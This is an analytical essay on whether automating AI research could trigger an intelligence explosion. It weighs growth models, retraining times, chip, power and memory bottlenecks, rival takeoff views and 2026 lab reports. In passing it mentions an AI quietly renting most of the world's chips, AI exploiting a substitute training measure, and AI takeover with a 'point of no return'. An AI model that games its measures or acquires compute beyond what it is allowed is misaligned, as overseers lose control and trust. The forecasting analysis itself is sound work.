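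In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast progress could be without these bottlenecks. The paper's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the exponent in the growth rule is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. From that starting point, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about nine doublings, or 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

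One reason for caution is that a λ of 1.40 is above the usual maximum of 1. A value that high would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio of λ to β only lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Other errors could be more serious. Chan and colleagues point out that computation and software improved together in the past, so some gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. Epoch AI adds that better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as software progress. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

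Tadepalli's model tries to avoid that last simplification by separating efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

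For efficiency, Tadepalli compares a 2.5-fold yearly improvement with 2.4-fold yearly growth in research staff, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For capability, the calculation uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are weak and the growth rates come from different periods. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research.

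The most uncertain input is how fast models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

All these estimates take a model of the ordinary economy, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, and apply it to inputs that might grow a thousandfold. As Ho and Whitfill note, the model doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. In a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could delay a singularity even after AI has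 automated the research.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Most of these models track efficiency, so they predict a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve much. Measuring intelligence directly is harder. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

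The evidence therefore doesn't show whether returns are above or below 1. Chan and colleagues note that returns must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. But Landauer's principle doesn't determine how much progress will happen before then, or how much each discovery helps with the next.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The growth rule treats improvement as continuous, but in practice one AI system helps build the next, and each round takes time. Ord argues that this generation time matters more than the size of each improvement. Each round can add only a finite amount, so ability could reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happened before then. The rounds would have to get shorter quickly enough for their total time to be finite.

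Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive rounds of improvement take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, they don't shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into any finite period. The first 31 rounds take about four years, and it takes more than 12,000 to fill ten years.

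If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum, ability can't grow to infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each round achieves. It can still grow exponentially if every round multiplies it by the same factor. For example, with one round a week and a gain of 50% each time, ability would rise more than a billionfold in a year. If that factor keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. A minimum round time is therefore a weaker restriction than the minimum doubling time in the example above, because one round could double ability several times.

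Ord thinks a constant gain per round is quite plausible, and describes the phases that an explosion would then have. At first, ability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling. A ceiling such as Landauer's limit would shape the last phase, but the speed of the earlier ones depends mainly on how short a round can be.

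### How long a round of retraining takes

A software round often includes training a new model from scratch, which takes about three months for a leading model. Cannell used the computation needed for training to set a minimum time for a takeoff without better software. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* assumes that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further level of ability would take ten times as much as the one before.

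If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level takes 10²⁷, which would keep every GPU in the world busy for ten days. If human level takes only 10²⁴, an AI that controlled all those GPUs might advance three levels in about a week. Cannell thought even this unlikely. He guessed that only about a tenth of the GPUs were available to rent, and renting all of them would have cost more than 20 million dollars a day. The AI would also have to train efficiently on chips scattered around the world. Otherwise it could use only a tenth or a hundredth of the computation, and each level would take 10 to 100 times longer.

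The stock of chips is now much larger (see the next section). For a rough calculation, suppose it equals 20 million of Cannell's GPUs. They could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, so the ten-day training run would take about 14 hours. But because each level needs ten times as much computation, 20 times as many chips would let an AI reach only one or two more levels in a week. Even 100 million chips would add only two.

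The computation needed for human-level AI matters at least as much and is very uncertain. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that the first AI able to automate all AI research would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a thousand times Cannell's upper estimate. Training it once would take nearly two months on all 20 million chips and would take more than three years on Cannell's original million.

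Cannell's bound also assumes that software stays fixed, but better software can reduce the computation each run needs. Forethought's note explains how this could shorten the rounds. Suppose software efficiency normally has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. To halve the length of the whole round, the developer must also halve the training time. One more doubling makes this possible, because the developer can use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The whole round then takes half as long after six doublings instead of five, so retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it.

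This assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over the research. If they still last 100 days, the delay is larger. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, the level of software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, 10 months with 30-day training runs, and 16 months with 100-day runs. Forethought concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training takes about three months.

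Some improvements don't require retraining a model from scratch. Developers can give it better instructions and tools, improve the program around it, or make it cheaper to run by storing its parameters with fewer bits. They can also train an existing model further, which takes far less computation than starting again. Each round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds to weeks, so a rapid takeoff is possible if the gains are large. But Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon. An agent that keeps rewriting the program around it, without changing the underlying model, is very unlikely to improve without limit.

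### A tenfold speed-up

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement would probably not lead to an intelligence explosion, although he still found one credible. In his paper on generation times, he warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI sped up progress tenfold and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much improvement as a decade at the human pace. Safety research, company decisions and government responses might not speed up nearly as much.

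The same calculation applies to Noosphere89's own limit. At the current pace, chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 45 years. A constant tenfold speedup from AI would cut that to about four and a half years.

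## Electricity, chips and factories as nearer limits

Even if chips and software stopped improving, an AI could still gain by using more chips and power. Noosphere89 assumed that this would take years because the supply of both grows slowly. Landauer's principle is irrelevant to that assumption, because that supply depends on power stations, factories and the waiting lists for both.

### Power and chips in late 2026

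The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.3 terawatts, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.7% of the total. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie attributes about 0.5% of the world's electricity use to AI, which comes to an average of 16 gigawatts. By mid-2026 AI was using tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

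A single site can now draw a gigawatt. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed at 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates some of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

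Analysts count chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were already running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, which is within the range of 20 to 100 million chips that the previous section used to estimate training times.

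| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% in 2025 | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% in 2025 | 1.7 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% a year | 2 years |
| Power capacity of the largest AI site | 2.3-fold a year | 10 months |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold in a year | 9 months |
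| Computing capacity of the largest AI site | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |

The two growth rates for the largest site come from separate analyses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the rate for power, and Cottier's *The record for computing capacity in a single data center* (2026) gives the rate for computing. Dividing the growth in computing by the growth in power gives a gain of about 43% a year in computing per watt, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures for chips. Most of the growth at the largest sites therefore comes from using more power, and the rest from better chips.

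Forecasts of data centres' electricity use differ widely. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by then if present trends continue. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple over five years, which implies growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. It expects equipment shortages to slow construction, and sees more room for faster growth after 2030.

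Noosphere89's premise is therefore right over weeks but doubtful over years. At 2.6-fold a year, computing capacity grows tenfold in about two and a half years. Chip efficiency, which he thought had almost no room left to improve, takes nearly seven years to grow tenfold.

Money may slow this growth before energy does. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that if the leading developers came to use most of the world's AI chips, total spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling annually. Three doublings would take spending to about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

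### From the factory to the grid

A new chip factory takes years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. These factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. LongPort, an investor website and a less reliable source, reports that ASML can build about 70 a year and will barely pass 100 by 2030, because the suppliers of its lenses and light sources can't expand quickly. LongPort describes this as a physical cap on the growth of AI computing power.

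The supply of AI chips has more room to grow than that suggests, because most advanced chips go into other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025. By outbidding the makers of phones and computers, they could get up to eight times as much silicon from the same factories. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI progress, assumed that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, the extra silicon would last about four years.

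Even when the factories exist, an AI chip takes about four months to make. TSMC fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and joins it to its memory roughly 8 weeks before. The joining step, called advanced packaging, was one of the two main bottlenecks in 2025, when the same four designers used over 90% of the world's capacity. But TSMC's packaging capacity had grown nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

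The chips also need a building and a power supply. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. Connecting to the grid is often slower. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports waits of years for grid connections, transformers, turbines and new transmission lines.

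A data centre that generates its own power avoids the wait for a grid connection but has to wait for turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025. It also needs spare capacity for breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA calculates that it must install 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses.

Part of the grid problem is timing. Power systems have to meet demand on the busiest few days of the year, so they have spare capacity on the others. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by just 0.25%. Operators don't already do this because it is difficult, and engineers are still working out how a training run could cope with the interruptions.

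### The memory shortage

The clearest bottleneck of 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It is the most expensive part of the chip, and nearly all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the gap between supply and demand was the widest in 25 years in the industry. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

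The memory shortage has spread beyond AI because the same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, all of which became more expensive to produce in 2025. AI chips use more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory, so their designers can gain little more by outbidding other buyers. Any further supply has to come from new production lines or from lines that now make ordinary memory.

These limits have nothing to do with thermodynamics. Reading a bit from ordinary computer memory takes more than a billion times the Landauer limit, so memory could become vastly more energy-efficient. But even a chip that used a millionth of the energy would have to be made on a production line, and there aren't enough production lines.

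### Whether power or chips run out first

Byrnes argued in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that energy efficiency hardly matters to the case for dangerous AI. In his example, an AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, while the US federal minimum wage is $7.25. Electricity alone would cost more than that wage only if the AI used more than about 3,600 times the brain's power.

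The chips would cost much more than the electricity. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so 20 kilowatts would run about ten chips of 1,000 watts each. These would cost nearly $10 an hour if each was bought for $34,000, the launch price of the H100, and used for four years. Electricity would bring the total to about $12 an hour, which is above the federal minimum wage but far below a researcher's salary. This supports Byrnes's view that the world will run out of GPUs long before it runs out of electricity. He also thought making more chips was far harder than making enough solar cells to power them.

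Cannell largely agreed, and called GPU production "by far the current bottleneck", but added that power would eventually matter. He wrote that the world produced less than 5 terawatts, which could run at most 250 million AIs using 20 kilowatts each. The IEA's figure for 2025 lowers that to about 160 million. AI's share of world electricity that year would have supported about 800,000.

These limits are serious if AI is to do most of the world's work. They matter much less for recursive self-improvement, because the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Replacing 10,000 researchers with 20-kilowatt AIs would take 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the New Carlisle site, not counting the power for their experiments.

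Byrnes also doubted that a dangerous AI would need the equivalent of many brains. He first took Cannell's figures to mean that chip factories were producing the equivalent of 5 million brains a year. Cannell didn't recognise that figure, and said his latest estimate was a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, with well over one GPU needed to match a brain. Byrnes then lowered his figure to perhaps 5,000, because he understood Cannell to see memory capacity as the main constraint. Cannell answered that memory limits the size of a model, while arithmetic and bandwidth limit its speed. Byrnes thought 5,000 would still be plenty, since Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. But that argument is about seizing power, and 5,000 extra researchers would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion.

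### Room to grow on Earth and in space

Chip production could eventually grow by many orders of magnitude. Forethought estimated its limit from the energy available to run the chips. It assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output in space would multiply this by another billion, or nine more orders of magnitude.

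AI has already used up some of the first factor. Its share can rise only 20- to 60-fold from Ritchie's 0.5% before it reaches 10 to 30%. Multiplying today's electricity generation alone by the factor of 3,000 gives about 10,000 terawatts, roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches land. Most solar panels on sale convert less than a quarter of that light into electricity, so covering every continent with them would not produce enough.

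Waste heat sets another limit, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add relatively little, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, and they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from space add their full output as heat.

By standard estimates, each extra watt per square metre over the whole Earth eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C. One watt per square metre is 510 terawatts, or about 31,000 times what AI used in 2025, so AI's power use could grow by about 4.5 orders of magnitude if people accepted that much warming and nothing else added heat. In Forethought's full estimate, AI uses 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts. Without solar power, that would warm the planet by roughly 1.5 to 5 °C, and the rest of the economy would release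 several times as much heat as AI.

So Forethought's five orders of magnitude are near the upper end of what the Earth could withstand, but this limit is a long way off. Growing by 4.5 orders of magnitude would take 15 doublings, or 15 years if AI's power use doubled every year. More efficient chips would also do more computation for the same heat.

Computers in space would not warm the Earth, but they would still have to radiate their own heat. A complete shell of collectors and computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to run at about 120 °C to radiate all of the Sun's output outwards. That temperature would raise the Landauer limit by only about a third. Building the shell would be harder. At one doubling a year, another billionfold increase would take another 30 years.

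### Which routes to a fast takeoff remain open

An intelligence explosion that depends on building many more chips can't happen in weeks with anything like today's industry. It would need new factories, lithography machines, memory lines and power supplies, and a shortage of any one of them could hold up the rest. Noosphere89 was right on this point, but the reasons don't depend on Landauer's limit.

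Better chip designs could spread faster, because they can use existing factories. Each new chip would still have to be designed and tested, and manufacturing it would take at least four more months. But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. If growth continued at that rate, a much better design could make up most of the world's capacity about a year after full production began.

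AI and robots might shorten the waits, but *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that they probably couldn't do so quickly, because even a fully automated supply chain would depend on power grids, the speed of robotic manufacturing, and human institutions. Working around a bottleneck also takes time. Indian drug companies in the 1990s invented much cheaper ways of making medicines, but they needed years of trials and negotiations with regulators to change the industry.

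That is a good argument against an industrial explosion within weeks, but a weaker one against an explosion within a few years. The 122-day data centre and the growth in packaging show that some lead times shrink a lot when buyers are willing to pay. Governments can change the rules for permits and grid queues. The months a wafer spends in the factory are harder to cut, because the steps have to be done in sequence. Robots would also have to be manufactured in large numbers before they could help. If they then cut the doubling time for computing capacity from nine months to three, a tenfold increase would take ten months instead of two and a half years.

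Software improvements need none of this, because they can run on machines that companies already have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. A company with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

A single company can also get more chips much faster than the world can make them. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing power then running, and OpenAI 10 to 15%. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, in one deal. In principle, OpenAI could have increased its computing power seven- to tenfold without anyone making a new chip, if the owners of the other chips had been willing to rent them out. It could also have doubled the computing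 power it used for research by diverting its own chips, about half of which were serving customers.

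## How the physical question divides views on takeoff speed

Most people in the debate would change their expected takeoff speed little or not at all if they turned out to be wrong about the physics. The physical limit can look like the main point of disagreement because Noosphere89, who expects a slow takeoff, thinks hardware is close to it, while Yudkowsky, who expects a fast one, thinks hardware is far from it. The table includes the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion at all, and some commenters who told Cannell that one gap in his case would be enough for a fast takeoff.

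| Whose view | Would the opposite physics change it? | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Noosphere89 | Yes | The energy that computation needs |
| Cannell | Partly | Practical limits of hardware, and little room left in software |
| Yudkowsky | Slightly | High returns to self-improvement |
| "One loophole" commenters | No | Several separate routes to a takeoff |
| Byrnes | No | Electricity is cheap compared with wages |
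| Forethought | Barely | Software gains, slowed by experiments and retraining |
| Thorstad | No | Diminishing returns and bottlenecks |

### Noosphere89, Cannell and Yudkowsky

In the comments on *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, Noosphere89 accepted that practical reversible or quantum computers would prove him wrong. By his own reasoning, he should change his mind sooner, because ordinary chips are still far from the Landauer limit. Gwern complained that the most reliable part of the argument was also the least important. The physics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the argument's other premises.

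Cannell's position is harder to classify. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he concludes that a takeoff within days is "possible but unlikely". He expects mostly smooth but transformative progress to a singularity around 2048, roughly in line with a model by the researcher David Roodman that extrapolates the long acceleration of world economic growth. Cannell says that the smaller of two products limits an AI's intelligence:

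intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

Thermodynamics restricts only one of these factors, FLOP per joule. Intelligence per FLOP, which depends on software, appears in both products, so a software breakthrough would raise both limits. Cannell therefore thinks that most of the uncertainty about a very rapid gain lies in software. He calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware, and supports it with his record of predicting that larger neural networks would succeed. If the brain turned out to be far from the practical limit, he would have to allow for faster gains from new hardware, but his doubts about software would remain.

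He lists four developments that would make a fast takeoff more likely:

- Matching the brain takes only the low end of his estimates of training computation.
- Someone finds a much better way to train AI on scattered computers.
- Far more AI chips become available to rent.
- Chips start to improve faster, instead of slowing down as he expects.

The third has at least partly happened, as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows. But that was an agreement between two companies, which is very different from an AI quietly renting most of the world's chips. The fourth hasn't happened, since the energy efficiency of leading chips is still growing at about 40% a year.

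Cannell also argues that humans have already had their own takeoff. Human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and language set people apart by letting each generation pass on what it had learned. He thinks that transition can happen only once, and that AI trained on human writing inherits its results. A commenter objected that if efficient brains and smooth progress rule out AI pulling far ahead of people, they should also have ruled out people pulling far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell's point about language partly answers this, but it depends on AI systems not finding a similarly large improvement in how they share knowledge. Copies of a model can already exchange information much faster than people can talk.

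If the brain were near the thermodynamic limit, Yudkowsky would lose one supporting argument, but he has another that doesn't depend on energy. Nerve cells can perform only about a hundred consecutive steps per second, while a chip can perform about a billion. Some calculations can't be divided up because each step needs the result of the one before. A chain of a billion such steps takes the chip one second and would take nerve cells nearly four months. A machine built for long chains can also simulate one built for many calculations at once, but a machine of the second kind doesn't run chains any faster by simulating the first. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled enough designer could build general intelligence that uses fewer operations than the brain.

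Cannell replied that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them when it performs one step at a time. In a single clock cycle, the same circuit could do tens of thousands of multiplications in parallel, which is why AI runs on GPUs. Serial work is therefore inefficient on modern hardware, but thinking may still sometimes benefit from it, so Cannell's reply doesn't refute a weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument.

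A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* pointed out that a program can't make its own hardware more thermodynamically efficient by rewriting its code. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky's scenario needs gains of many orders of magnitude, that these must come from software or hardware, and that Yudkowsky cites the brain's inefficiency to support the hardware part. The hardware part relies on nanotechnology, or machines built molecule by molecule. Cannell considers this approach close to hopeless because living cells are already about as good as such machines can be. If he is right, Yudkowsky's takeoff would need much larger gains from software.

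### One way round is enough, if it is fast

Commenters under the same post raised the more general objection to Cannell that anyone who wants to rule out a takeoff has to block every route to it. They argued that a takeoff could come from better software or from a slightly superhuman AI that designs better hardware for itself. "It only takes one loophole," one wrote. Another listed reversible chips, optical connections, lab-grown brain tissue and making more GPUs as possible routes.

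Having several possible routes does make it more likely that at least one works. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each, for example, would give a 49% chance. But the routes aren't fully independent, because a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research on all of them, and they differ greatly in speed. Cannell replied that making more GPUs takes time and that even a tenfold increase couldn't happen quickly. A route that takes ten years to get AI past a supposed ceiling can't produce a takeoff within months. Better software is the only route listed that doesn't have to wait for new equipment.

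Byrnes would not change his mind either, since his point about cheap electricity holds however efficient the brain is. But that point is mainly about whether AI could become dangerous, rather than how quickly.

In Forethought's analysis, the limit affects how far AI can improve much more than how fast. Forethought first estimated the total headroom, including chip production with energy captured on Earth, at 24 orders of magnitude. If chips could not become any more efficient, that would fall by about six, to about 18, of which 13 would come from software. Its estimates of speed depend mainly on the returns to research, the need for experiments and the length of training runs.

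### Thorstad's case without thermodynamics

Thorstad reaches a more sceptical conclusion than Noosphere89 and doesn't use Landauer's principle. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and Riley Harris has summarised it for the Effective Altruism Forum. It disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months. Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary and thinks people should consider it unlikely until someone produces strong evidence for it.

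His first reason for doubt is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put far more money and people into research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

That example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. If transistor counts double every two years, they double about 21 times in 43 years. If research effort had to grow 18-fold to sustain this, it doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. In the growth models described earlier, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and the improved technology supplies the research effort itself. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without preventing an explosion. This calculation isn't a forecast for chips, because better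 designs still have to be manufactured.

Thorstad's argument about hardware and intelligence is stronger. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Harris cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. These diminishing returns make it harder to create a much smarter AI by adding computation. They don't limit the number of copies in the same way, since twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

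The remaining reasons are bottlenecks and constraints. If one essential part of AI research can't speed up, it will hold back the rest, and physical and financial limits will make progress more expensive. Energy is one of those limits, but only a practical one. A commenter replied that researchers can often work around a shortage. If they lack data, for example, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computation to generate more. Another wrote that the bottleneck argument would also have implied that AI could never surpass people at chess or Go.

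Thorstad then examines two arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person and designed the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that one example shows at most that the relation held at one point, and an explosion needs it to keep holding as intelligence increases. Turing also had contemporaries who were probably more intelligent than him but didn't design the first computer.

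The other argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed that the capacity of computers had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. If so, AI that added to the effort would shorten each doubling. But the history of chips shows that the effort was growing rapidly all along.

Commenters on Harris's summary objected that standard economic models predict accelerating growth despite diminishing returns, provided that AI can replace human workers and that more output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper agreed that diminishing returns aren't decisive, and said they only raise the standard of evidence for predicting an explosion. Another commenter asked what evidence, short of an explosion, could meet that standard. Estimates of the returns to AI research are one possibility. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is too high to support much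 confidence in Thorstad's verdict, but they are too uncertain to overturn it.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, reports that by September AI was writing 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of completed pieces of work were fully autonomous, meaning a person had given instructions fewer than three times. In the rest, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI wrote 80 to 90% of their code.

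If research consisted only of programming and AI did its share instantly, a share of 91.3% would make research 11 times as fast, while a share of 11.9% would make it only 1.14 times as fast. Neither percentage properly measures how much research AI has automated, but the lower one fits Google's finding much better. The amount of code AI writes is weak evidence of whether takeoff has begun.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's stronger competitive position (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to a new model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if experiments and training runs take as long as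 before. The company may also have sped up after September. It also had a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to emphasize it in an interview about competition.

Anthropic's evidence points to some acceleration. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is more useful because it comes from outside the company. If the steeper slope dprkay found in its graph lasted, 20 years of progress at the old rate would take about 12. OpenAI has reported a huge increase in the computation it spends on AI for internal coding, but that measures how much AI it uses, and using more AI doesn't necessarily speed up research.

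These results slightly favour the views that stress bottlenecks, including Thorstad's and Forethought's. They also fit Cannell's forecast of smooth progress. They are weak evidence against a fast takeoff because most people who expect one think it will begin only when AI can do nearly all of the research. Suppose someone expecting a slow takeoff would have given Google's finding a 90% chance, and someone expecting a fast one 70%. A reader who thought the two equally likely should then move from 50% to 56% in favour of a slow takeoff. Cannell is right that every year without a sudden takeoff is evidence against one, but by the same reasoning each year is only weak evidence until AI can work without people.

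The results are no evidence for Noosphere89's argument, because the delays at the laboratories came from human supervision, experiments and training time, and the chips used millions of times the minimum energy. 虎嗅网 adds that results can be hard to check. A computer can check whether an AI has won a game or completed a proof, but nobody has an automatic test for a good research direction, and an AI trained on a substitute measure may learn to exploit it.

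### Learning from failures

Takeoff speed matters to safety researchers mainly because it affects how many times they can try again. Cannell describes the danger of a sudden takeoff during training as "one critical try", in which people have no chance to learn from an AI that turns out not to share their aims. If it takes three months to find a failure, understand it and test a remedy, there is time for 20 attempts in a five-year takeoff, four in a one-year takeoff and none in a one-week takeoff.

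Noosphere89 therefore wanted alignment researchers to do more experiments, get quick feedback and make "productive mistakes". He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues had worked mainly on theory, should give up research and concentrate on raising awareness. He named sandwiching, a method proposed by Ajeya Cotra, as a better model. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system knows less than a group of experts but more than a second group of people. The second group tries to get good work out of the system, and the experts check how well the group succeeded. This imitates a future in which AI knows more than everyone, but with experts who can still check the answers.

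This advice doesn't depend on Landauer's principle, because experiments are useful whenever there is time for them. But the post is inconsistent about how much time is left. Noosphere89 borrows the idea of a point of no return, after which work to reduce AI risk becomes much less valuable because an AI takeover is inevitable. He places this point between AI's victories at Go in the mid-2010s and the Chinchilla paper of 2022, so it has already passed. Yet he still asks for more alignment researchers and money, arguing that people can influence the outcome, which makes sense only if they can improve a takeover they can no longer prevent.

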